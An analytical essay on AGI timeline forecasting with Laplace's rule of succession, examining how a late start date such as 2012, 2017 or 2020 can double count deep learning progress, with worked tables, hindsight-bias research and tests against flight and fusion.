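The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With one virtual success, the odds of AGI within the next m years are m/(N − 1 + n), where 1/N is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failures. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 reduces n from 70 to 14. Under Laplace's rule, N − 1 is 1, so the odds of AGI by 2040 rise from 14/71 to 14/15, and the probability rises from 16% to 48%. The move multiplies the odds by 71/15, or about 4.7.

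If the forecaster moved the start because deep learning has worked so well, the factor of 4.7 is the weight they have given to that success. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 again for the same success would raise the probability from 48% to 81.5% without any new information.

The table repeats this calculation for other inputs. The first column gives the chance of AGI by 2040 with a 1956 start. In the other columns, the left number is the chance with a later start, and the right number is the chance after the forecaster applies the same increase in odds again.

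| First-trial probability | 1956 | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 16% | 48% / 82% | 58% / 91% | 67% / 95% |
| 1/20 | 14% | 30% / 53% | 33% / 61% | 36% / 67% |
| 1/50 | 10.5% | 18% / 30% | 19% / 33% | 20% / 36% |
| 1/100 | 7.7% | 11.0% / 15.6% | 11.5% / 16.9% | 11.8% / 17.7% |
| 1/300 | 3.7% | 4.3% / 5.0% | 4.3% / 5.2% | 4.4% / 5.3% |

Double counting is a very large mistake under Laplace's rule and almost harmless at 1/300. It multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the forecast is for 2030 or 2040, because m cancels. A forecaster would probably do it unintentionally, by raising the forecast because 48% looks low given what the latest models can do. That adjustment could multiply the odds by more or less than 4.7.

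Statisticians call a prior data-dependent if someone set it by looking at the data. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. Someone who began with no view about the coin should now be 89% confident that it favours heads. If they take this opinion as their prior and update on the same ten tosses again, their confidence rises to 96%.

Data-dependent priors can be harmless when there are many similar cases. A statistician estimating the abilities of several hundred baseball players can use all their results to work out how much players differ, then use that as the prior for each player. No single player affects the prior much, so counting each player's results twice has little effect. AGI is a single case with a single history, so this defence doesn't apply.

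### Old evidence and imagined ignorance

To avoid counting progress twice, a forecaster needs an estimate that leaves the progress out, but everyone forecasting in 2026 already knows about it. The philosopher Clark Glymour described the general difficulty, now called the problem of old evidence, in 1980. In Bayesian reasoning, a fact that someone is already sure of has a probability of 1, so updating on it changes nothing and it can't support a theory. Yet old facts clearly can support theories. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained the difference, physicists took the extra shift as strong evidence for the theory.

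A common answer is to ask what someone would have believed without knowing the fact. Davidson does this in his forecast by imagining a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research, along with the news that AGI had not arrived. This person knows nothing of the field's methods or achievements, or of when researchers expect AGI.

Someone in that position could not start the count at AlexNet, the transformer or GPT-3, because they would never have heard of them. But they would know how much compute the largest systems used, and might notice that it began growing much faster around 2010.

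Even Davidson doesn't isolate the person completely. He lets them know that most experts consider AGI possible in principle, citing a 2017 survey. He also sometimes adjusts his inputs after checking whether the resulting probabilities look reasonable, which must have been hard to do in 2021 without thinking of GPT-3.

Experiments on hindsight bias suggest that people are bad at imagining their own ignorance. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing which had happened. Four other groups each read that a different one of these outcomes had happened. In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told an outcome gave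 it a higher probability than people who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

Fischhoff then asked new participants to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the outcome 9.2 points more likely than the uninformed group had. In a third experiment he asked people to guess how uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points.

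The reported outcome also changed which facts people considered important. One sentence about the war said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated this the most relevant fact in the description, while those who had read that the Gurkas won rated it much less relevant. Someone who knows that neural networks succeeded may find AlexNet an obvious turning point for the same reason.

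The size of the bias is uncertain, because attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021, as part of a study with 890 participants.

People can also learn from an outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars exactly like this one, two of which the Gurkas won. If the Gurkas win a fifth, the judge is right to put their chance in the next one above 50%. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his research, he distinguishes the bias from this kind of learning.

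The success of deep learning is also evidence about AGI, and a forecaster should use it. But a forecaster who believes this success was already clear in 2012, and includes it in the prior for that reason, makes a mistake by then updating on it again as new evidence.

### Other dates the same forecaster could have chosen

A forecaster who tries only one start date can still build hindsight into it. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a similar problem in psychology. A researcher may run only one analysis, but would have run another that seemed just as reasonable if the data had come out differently.

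Two of Gelman and Loken's examples are studies that the same journal published in 2013. One tested whether the menstrual cycle affects the colour of women's clothes, and compared days 6–14 with all other days. The other tested whether it affects women's political views, and compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, leaving out the rest. Both found statistically significant effects. Gelman and Loken think each choice can seem like the only sensible one to a researcher who has seen the data, and they don't accuse anyone of searching for a window that gave a significant result.

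In the same way, 2012 can seem like the only sensible start date. If the expert systems of the early 1980s, which applied rules written by specialists, had developed into today's general-purpose assistants, the same forecaster would probably count from about 1980, with equally good reasons.

The comparison is limited because Gelman and Loken mainly criticise p-values, which depend on what researchers would have done with data they never saw, whereas a Bayesian forecast depends only on what happened. They sympathise with researchers who reply that they only reported what they found, and they accept that a finding can still be evidence once researchers stop claiming statistical significance for it. But they insist that a proper Bayesian analysis must use all the data, not just the comparison someone chose to highlight. For AGI, this means including the approaches that looked promising but failed.

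Gelman and Loken also object to assuming, as Laplace's rule does, that every possible success rate is equally likely beforehand. In a study of extrasensory perception, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Under that assumption, the result makes it more than 99% probable that the true rate is above 50%. Gelman and Loken consider the assumption inappropriate because earlier attempts to demonstrate such effects had not gone well. A forecaster who restarts the count and applies Laplace's rule likewise sets aside the earlier failures and treats every success rate as equally likely.

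#### No neutral starting point

Choosing a start date is also an example of the reference class problem. The probability someone gives an event depends on which group of cases they compare it with. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons is in three groups: 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. These groups have different death rates, and an insurer can't tell from the rates alone which one to use. Similarly, 2027 will be a year of AI research, deep learning and large language models. The number of failures so far is 70, 14 or 6, depending on the group.

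The philosopher Alan Hájek, who also reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability that gives people real guidance about what to believe, not only theories that define probability as a frequency. In his view, a probability is always relative to some condition, so the chance of AGI given a count from 2012 is well defined. But he conceded that people still have to decide which condition should guide their beliefs, and his argument doesn't settle that.

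Choosing 1956 as the start date also involves a substantial claim about AI, that a year of failure in 1960 should carry the same weight as one in 2025. This weakens the third step of the charge.

A 1956 start date does make double counting easier to avoid, because it uses none of the progress since then. A forecaster can add that progress later without wondering how much of it the date already includes. But a forecaster who never adds it leaves out most of the evidence.

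### Restarting at every breakthrough

If a breakthrough justifies restarting the count, the next one may justify it too. Consider a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule and restarts in 2012, 2017 and 2020. These restarts are followed by five, three and six years of failure. The rule assigns these runs probabilities of 1/6, 1/4 and 1/7, which multiply to 1/168. If the forecaster restarts only in 2012, the rule assigns the same fourteen years of failure a probability of 1/15.

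Under Laplace's rule, the record already counts heavily against repeated restarts. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it hardly counts at all. The forecaster who restarted three times gave the fourteen failures an 87.1% chance, and the one who restarted once gave them 87.6%. A forecaster who starts with such a low probability could keep restarting for decades before the record counted much against doing so.

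Restarting distorts the forecast more over longer periods. A forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and restarts every five years will never go below 1/104, even if AGI is impossible. After a century without AGI, this forecaster is back at 1/100, while one who never restarted has reached 1/200. After a thousand years, the figures are 1/100 and 1/1100.

Their forecasts are also inconsistent. On the first day, the formula gives about a 50% chance of AGI within a century, but the yearly chances they later use, with a restart every five years, combine to 63% over the same century.

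Davidson uses a simpler case to show how this kind of contradiction arises. Alex has a red button and gives equal weight to two theories, that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and that the button never makes a sound. He doesn't change these weights when a press is silent, so he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of hearing something in the first three presses. But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing something can't be more than 50%. To avoid the contradiction, Alex needs to give more weight to the silent theory after each silent press. A forecaster who keeps restarting the count ignores the same kind of evidence.

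A breakthrough can still be a good reason to raise the forecast, provided that its absence lowers it. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance. They think there is a 20% chance of a major breakthrough next year, which would raise their estimate to 18%. A year without a breakthrough must then lower it to 8%, because 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8% = 10%. If their estimate wouldn't fall, 10% was too low. Someone who moves the start date to each new breakthrough, but counts a year without one as just one more failure, usually leaves out this reduction.

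### Epoch's correction

Sevilla and Erdil, whose time-invariant rule Epoch AI published, offer a correction for a related problem. Records of rare events often begin with the first event someone wrote down. A forecaster who starts counting there will always find at least one event, because they chose a start that includes it.

With S successes in T years, their rule puts the chance of no success in the next t years at

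**(1 + t/T)^−(S+1)**

If the count begins at a recorded success, they subtract that success, which changes the exponent to −S. They reason that an event with probability 1 carries no information, which is also the starting point of Glymour's problem.

The correction can make a big difference. In one example, a forecaster knows only that Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or above happened seven years ago. Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of another within seven and a half years at 52%. Counting the known earthquake as a success would have raised it to 77%.

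This can't help with a count that begins with AlexNet, because the successes in the formula have to be cases of the event being forecast, and there has been no AGI. S is therefore 0, and the rule gives AGI a chance of t/(T + t), as before. Subtracting a success that never happened would make the exponent 0 and the chance of no AGI 100% over any period.

The correction would work for a forecast of breakthroughs. If AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 count as three successes since 2012, the chance of another by the end of 2030 is 53% with the correction and 63% without it. To turn this into a forecast of AGI, the forecaster would need to know how many more breakthroughs AGI requires. People also chose the three successes afterwards.

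The reasoning behind the correction also applies to AGI, although the arithmetic doesn't. A forecaster who counts from 2012 because of AlexNet's success can't also cite that success as a reason to raise the result, since the choice of start date already takes it into account.

### Using progress once

Evidence can enter a forecast through either the prior or an update, as long as it is counted only once. Davidson remarks that his own prior is technically a posterior, since it already takes account of the failure to build AGI by 2020. A forecaster who uses the success of deep learning to choose the start date, and does not update on it again, has not double counted it. Laplace's rule then gives them a 48% chance of AGI by 2040. They would get the same result by starting in 1956 and multiplying the odds by 4.7 to account for deep learning.

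This is a good reply, and it reduces the first step of the objection to a rule against double counting. Choosing a late start date because of recent progress is an error only if the forecaster then counts that progress again.

The reader may make the second count, though. Davidson suggests that readers treat his result as a starting point and ask whether the remaining evidence points higher or lower. A reader who does this with a forecast that starts in 2012 will naturally think of deep learning and raise the number, unaware that the author has already included it. Each step is reasonable on its own. An author who publishes such a forecast should therefore explain why they chose the date, and should not present the result as a pure outside view.

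#### One breakthrough with two effects

A forecaster can also be right to use a breakthrough in two places. A breakthrough may suggest that AGI is easier than people thought. It may also suggest that earlier researchers failed because they lacked something, which makes their failure less informative.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. Independently of that, they think there is a 50% chance that early researchers had an essential tool. The researchers could have succeeded only if they had the tool and AGI is easy, and in that case their chance of success was 50%.

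- The early researchers fail. The chance that AGI is easy falls from 50% to 43%.
- A breakthrough follows. It was twice as likely to happen if AGI is easy, and four times as likely if the early researchers lacked the tool. The chance that AGI is easy rises to 64%.

The breakthrough multiplies the odds that AGI is easy by 2.4. This is the product of a factor of 2 from its direct evidence about AGI and a factor of 1.2 because it makes the old failures weaker evidence that AGI is hard.

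A forecaster who restarts the count after the breakthrough discards the old failures and puts the chance back at 50%. Applying only the direct factor of 2 then gives 67%, which is slightly too high because the breakthrough doesn't prove that the tool was missing. Applying the full factor of 2.4 gives 71%, which is further off because it allows for the weakness of the old failures twice.

It isn't always a mistake to restart the count because of deep learning and then raise the estimate for the same reason, but the raise must include only what deep learning shows directly about AGI. People find this hard to separate in practice, because someone who asks how much deep learning has changed their mind about AGI will probably think of its whole effect, including the doubt it cast on older research.

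### Changes that people can date only afterwards

A real change often can't be dated until later. If a factory manager discovers in June that a machine has been producing more faulty parts since March, the new count should begin in March, even though nobody knew about the change then. Statisticians routinely date changes this way, using data from both before and after. So picking 2012 or 2017 in retrospect doesn't make those dates wrong.

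The factory's records, however, contain faulty parts, and the manager can see that they became more frequent, whereas the record for AGI contains only failures. A run of failures can't show when success became more likely, and if anything it counts against a recent restart. Under Laplace's rule, if a new regime began in 2012, the probability of the next fourteen failures was 1/15, or about 7%. If the regime that began in 1956 continued, it was 57/71, or about 80%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the figures are 88% and 92%, so the record is barely evidence for either view over the other.

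Any evidence that a new regime began in 2012 must therefore come from something other than the absence of AGI. If a forecaster chooses that date because of what AI systems have achieved, the prior already reflects those achievements, and the forecaster can't count them again in full when updating it.

Evidence about inputs avoids this problem, and so does a threshold named in advance. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹³ operations a second, and expected a supercomputer to reach that level before 2010. A forecaster who adopted his estimate in 1988 could have planned to start the count around 2010, regardless of progress in AI.

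Davidson's compute thresholds offer less protection against hindsight, because he published them in 2021, after GPT-3 had made large training runs look important. His figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is also a hundred times Moravec's. Someone choosing between such estimates today knows which start date each implies, and may prefer the one that fits the history of deep learning. An early prediction therefore protects against hindsight only if the forecaster would have chosen it at the time.

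Requiring every date to be fixed in advance also seems excessive. Gelman and Loken recommend that researchers register their analysis beforehand where they can, but admit that they could never have formed their own most important hypotheses without looking at the data. They suggest testing such hypotheses on new data where possible, which is difficult here because the first arrival of AGI can happen only once.

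### How far the charge holds for each date

The hindsight objection is strongest against 2017, which people now choose because of the language models that came later. A forecaster who starts in 2017 has therefore already counted GPT-3 and its successors as evidence, and has little progress left to add. If they begin at 1/20 and count that progress again with the same weight, their estimate for 2040 rises from 33% to 61%.

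Whether a 2012 start date builds in hindsight depends on why it was chosen. Someone who starts around 2012 because training compute began to grow faster has used a fact about inputs, which even a person in Davidson's isolation would have known. They can still treat AI's achievements as new evidence, so the charge of hindsight mostly fails. Someone who starts there because of AlexNet has already used AlexNet's result and should leave that result out of any later update. They can still count what happened afterwards, as long as they would have chosen the date on what people knew in 2013. For someone who chose 2012 because deep learning eventually produced today's models, the charge holds as fully as it does for 2017.

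The second step of the charge is weakest against 2020, which some people recognised as a turning point at the time. A forecaster who chooses 2020 for the same reasons has used the scaling laws and GPT-3 but nothing later, so the progress from 2021 to 2026 is still available as evidence. A count from 2020 may be free of hindsight, but it isn't a pure outside view. The scaling laws describe how well AI systems perform, so the person in isolation could not have known about them.

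This defence of 2020 works only for someone who would have kept the date if AI had stalled in 2021. Many people who choose it today probably wouldn't have, because they find GPT-3 important largely for what it led to. Misjudging this also distorts the forecast more for 2020 than for the earlier dates. Under Laplace's rule, counting the progress twice raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 67% to 95%, although with a first-trial probability of 1/100 the chance rises only from 12% to 18%.

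## Ways to use the dates without counting progress twice

A forecaster can avoid counting progress twice by choosing the start date from inputs alone and saving AI's achievements for a later update. The forecaster could also keep 1956 as the start date and add all the progress since 2012 in one explicit update, or spread the weight over several start dates. It would also help to know whether restarting the count after a breakthrough would have worked for older technologies.

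### A date from inputs alone

The person in Davidson's thought experiment has been isolated since 1956 and has learned about AI only what inputs went into the research and that AGI hasn't been built. They may use common sense and the record of other sciences, but not estimates of how much compute AGI would take. They can't even rule out AGI within two years on the grounds that current systems are too weak.

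A forecaster can imitate this person by looking for a break in the figures on inputs, without considering what the systems could do, and starting the count there. The forecaster then adds the systems' achievements as new evidence.

Of the three dates, this person could have identified only 2012, and only roughly. Training compute grew about 2.2-fold every two years before 2010 and about 16-fold every two years afterwards. Individual systems vary a lot around the trend, but by 2012 or 2013 the person in isolation could have suspected a change, which they would have dated to about 2010. They might have noticed another change in late 2015, when a group of much larger systems appeared. They would have had no reason to pick 2017 or 2020. Language models did begin to grow faster at around the time of the transformer, but someone who hears only totals for the whole field wouldn't know that.

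With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting from 2010 gives a 3.4% chance of AGI by 2030 and 10.9% by 2040, almost the same as counting from 2012. Faster growth is a reason to give recent years more weight rather than to restart the count. If each year since 2010 counts as 3.5 older years, because compute doubled about 3.5 times as fast, there have been 54 + 56 = 110 failures since 1956, and the four years to 2030 count as 14 trials. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then 14/(99 + 110 + 14), or 6.3%, nearly twice the 3.4% from restarting in 2010. Discarding the earlier years would normally require an estimate of how much compute AGI needs, which the person in isolation may not use.

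Growth in inputs is also some evidence of progress, because companies rarely multiply their spending on something that keeps disappointing them. Davidson notes that fast growth in the number of researchers is evidence that earlier research went well, but his models ignore this evidence. He also considers a $100 billion training run plausible only if earlier systems had shown promise and made money. A forecaster who knows that compute has grown a millionfold can already guess that the research is going well. When they later update on the achievements, they should ask how surprising those achievements are given the money spent. This will usually justify a smaller update than asking how impressive they are.

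### Counting from 1956 and updating once

A forecaster who doesn't want to move the start date can count from 1956, work out the odds of AGI by 2040, and then multiply them by a single number to account for progress since 2012. By Bayes' rule, that number is the probability of seeing this progress if AGI will arrive by 2040, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI won't.

Suppose the forecaster thinks progress at least this good by 2026 had a 60% chance if AGI arrives by 2040 and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The factor is then 60/20 = 3. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this raises the odds of AGI by 2040 from 14/169 to 42/169, and the probability from 7.7% to 20%. The table shows the result for other factors.

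| First-trial probability | No update | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 14% | 24% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| 1/100 | 7.7% | 14% | 20% | 29% | 45% |
| 1/300 | 3.7% | 7% | 10% | 16% | 28% |

The factor has to include the doubt that deep learning casts on older failures, since the count from 1956 still includes all of them.

In his appendix on other evidence, Davidson says more about which way to update a forecast than about how far. The gap between current systems and AGI should lower the near-term forecast by an amount that depends on how wide the gap looks, how fast it is closing, how steady that pace is likely to be, and how confident the forecaster is in these judgments. Surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his, so a forecaster who trusts them should move towards them. Output per person in the United States has grown at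 a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that anything like AGI will soon speed it up. But many models fitted to the much longer history of world output predict faster growth this century. A forecaster who updates only on good news from AI companies leaves out this evidence.

One way to check the size of the factor is to consider how a stall in deep learning would have changed the forecast. The estimates of 60% and 20% imply that a stall had a 40% chance if AGI arrives by 2040 and an 80% chance if it doesn't. A stall should therefore have halved the odds of AGI by 2040, lowering the forecast from 7.7% to 4.0%. Someone who would have barely lowered their forecast after a stall should use a factor closer to 1.

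Expert forecasts offer a rougher check. The 2026 panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is roughly what a forecaster gets by starting from a first-trial probability of 1/100 and applying a factor of 3. But those experts have seen the same progress, so a forecaster who moves towards their estimate and also applies a factor for progress counts that progress twice.

With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start date from 1956 to 2020 multiplies the odds by 1.6. Dropping every failure on record would multiply them by only 1.7, so someone who thinks recent progress deserves a factor of 3 can't express that by changing the date.

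Putting everything into one factor avoids counting the same progress twice. A forecaster who gives AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 a factor of 2 each multiplies the odds by 8. That would be right only if GPT-3 was as surprising to someone who knew about the earlier two as to someone who didn't. Anyone impressed by AlexNet in 2012 should have expected more good results, so the later factors should be smaller. If they are 1.5 and 1.2, the combined factor is 3.6.

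A single factor also can't reflect that the same evidence can favour AGI in the 2030s more than AGI in the next four years. The forecaster can instead divide the future into periods and give each its own factor. Suppose that, compared with a world where AGI arrives after 2040 or never, the progress seen so far is twice as likely if AGI arrives between 2027 and 2030, and four times as likely if it arrives between 2031 and 2040. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2030 then rises from 2.3% to 3.9% and the chance by 2040 from 7.7% to 22%, a pattern that moving the start date can't produce.

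This procedure's weakness is that people choose the factor already knowing how deep learning turned out. Sensible people could choose 2 or 10, and with a first-trial probability of 1/100, that range puts the probability of AGI by 2040 anywhere from 14% to 45%, a far wider spread than the one between start dates. Still, readers who disagree with the factor can see it and replace it, which is difficult when the same judgement is hidden in the choice of 2012.

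### Weights on several dates

In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Davidson explains that a start date should mark when the event became much more likely. For example, the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, could not collapse before it was built, and a nuclear war could not happen before two countries had nuclear weapons. Where no date stands out, he recommends averaging the forecasts from several plausible dates. The forecaster can also adjust each date's weight in the average according to how well its rule predicted the record so far.

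His own study does this with a mixture of dates and trials. Splitting his central estimate into 85% for 1956 and 15% for a late start is a simplification, as is splitting the high one into 20% and 80%. In the central estimate, the 15% goes to the compute rule that starts counting at 10²¹ operations, nothing goes to 2000, and the other 85% includes 10% for AGI being impossible. The high estimate gives 50% to rules that start in 2000, 20% to the compute threshold, 20% to compute rules that start in 1956, and 10% to AGI being impossible.

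Davidson found that rules with a late start lose little weight when AGI fails to arrive. In each comparison, he split the weight equally between a calendar rule, which counts years from 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and one other rule, then updated on the absence of AGI by 2020. A rule based on very fast growth in research fell from 50% to 38% if it started in 1956, but only to 48% if it started in 2000. The compute rule that starts at 10²¹ operations rose to 55%, even though it implied a much higher probability of AGI by 2036 than the calendar rule did.

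The same thing happens with the dates compared here. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1956, 2012, 2017 and 2020, and uses a first-trial probability of 1/20 for each. Under this rule, the probability of n failures in a row is 19/(19 + n). The forecaster multiplies each date's weight by that probability, using the number of failures since that date, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

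| Start date | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI through 2026 | Updated weight | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 25% | 21% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 2012 | 25% | 58% | 26% | 11% | 30% |
| 2017 | 25% | 68% | 30% | 13% | 33% |
| 2020 | 25% | 76% | 34% | 14% | 36% |
| Combined | | | | 12% | 31% |

If the weights had stayed equal, the combined chances would have been 10% and 28%. Updating on the absence of AGI has therefore raised the forecast, which looks wrong. This happens because the 1956 rule covers 70 years without AGI and the 2020 rule covers only six.

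The arithmetic is sound if the 2020 rule stands for the claim that AGI was impossible until 2020 and then became possible. That claim predicted 64 years of failure with certainty, so those years should increase its weight. But anyone who made it in 1956 would have had to pick 2020 from all the other years in which AGI might have become possible, so its initial weight should have been very small. Equal weights instead give a total of 75% to three years that nobody in 1956 could have named. Davidson insists that initial weights should not reflect the failure to build AGI. They should not reflect deep learning's success either, unless the forecaster leaves that success out of later updates.

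How much this matters depends on how the forecaster spreads the initial weights. Each row below uses a first-trial probability of 1/20.

| Initial weights | Updated weight on 1956 | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on each of the four dates | 10% | 12% | 31% |
| 50% on 1956, the rest split equally between 2012, 2017 and 2020 | 24% | 11% | 29% |
| 50% on 1956, the rest spread evenly over every year from 1957 to 2056 | 26% | 5% | 17% |

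The last row includes years that haven't happened yet, because AGI may still be out of reach. Those years get 37% of the weight, while 2012, 2017 and 2020 together get about 2.5%. Not knowing the date in advance lowers the forecast for 2040 by nearly half.

An even spread over a century is arbitrary and probably gives the early 2010s too little weight. The faster growth of compute justifies giving those years more, and it doesn't depend on what AI systems achieved. Formal change-point models are a more elaborate version of the same procedure. They are hardly worth the effort for a forecaster who starts at 1/100, since equal weights on the four dates give 3.3% by 2030 and 10.8% by 2040, close to what any of the recent dates gives alone.

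### A test on other technologies

If restarting the count after a breakthrough is a good habit, it should have improved forecasts of other inventions. There seems to be no published test of this. The closest is *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs in practice* (Sempere, 2023), which applies the rule to 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures, using the year each was proposed. The rule gave a 90% chance that mathematicians would solve between 6 and 16 of them within three years, and between 11 and 24 within five. The three-year check was due in early 2026, but no result seems to have appeared. The experiment would test Laplace's rule but not the effect of restarting the count, because each conjecture has only one start date.

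Powered flight and nuclear fusion show what a proper test would involve. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley set out the basic layout of the modern aeroplane, with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion. In 1891 Otto Lilienthal began his glider flights in Germany. Consider a forecaster at the end of 1900 who uses a first-trial probability of 1/20. Counting from Cayley gives a 7.7% chance of powered flight within ten years, and restarting with Lilienthal gives 26%. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, so the restart did better. (Even the slow count did well by the standards of the day. According to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years*, the newspaper made its prediction 69 days before the flight.)

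For fusion, the count could begin in 1951, when Lyman Spitzer started a project at Princeton, or in 1968, when Soviet researchers announced impressive results from the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic device. With the same first-trial probability, a forecast made at the end of 1970 gives a 44% chance of a fusion plant supplying electricity to a grid by 2000 if the count starts in 1951, and 59% if it restarts in 1968. No plant did, so restarting the count made the forecast less accurate here.

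Restarting made the actual outcome 3.4 times as probable for flight, but only about three quarters as probable for fusion. Multiplied together, the two cases favour restarting by about 2.5 to 1. This is very weak evidence, because both cases were chosen with their outcomes already known. It would take about four cases like fusion to cancel one like flight, and historians of technology write far more about the Wright brothers than about projects that went nowhere. Lilienthal is also an obvious start date mainly because the Wrights succeeded after him.

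A fair test would need to go something like this:

1. Take the targets from lists that people wrote before they knew the outcome. Davidson suggests looking at what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, though he didn't carry this out. Open Philanthropy has scored 100 forecasts for the year 2000 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and about 45% were accurate, so that list has plenty of failures in it.
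2. Write down what counts as a breakthrough, then have people apply the definition using only documents from before a cut-off year.
3. At each cut-off, make one forecast that counts from the start of the field and another that counts from the latest breakthrough, choosing the first-trial probability in the same way for both.
4. Compare the probabilities that the two methods gave to what actually happened, over all the cases.

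The first step matters most, because a list of technologies that arrived contains nothing but successes.

Some of the groundwork exists in a public data set on ten ambitious technologies, including fusion and AI up to its first slump. Its guide, *Overview*, describes yearly records of 30 factors that may have influenced each field, and the years when each field began and became self-sustaining. But ten technologies are too few, and the guide describes choosing the milestone years as the part that needs the most subjective judgement.

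A good result on old inventions might not carry over to AGI. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes an analysis that found that the gap between an invention becoming possible and someone making it has narrowed over time. If so, a test dominated by nineteenth-century inventions would make restarts look worse than they are today. Some of those gaps were also due to a lack of demand, which is not a problem for AGI. The safety brake for elevators, for example, probably had to wait until more people wanted elevators.

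Even a large test could provide little evidence about the low first-trial probabilities that Davidson prefers. At 1/300, the flight forecasts are 2.4% and 3.1%, and the fusion forecasts are 8.6% and 9.1%. Detecting differences that small would require a very long list of technologies.
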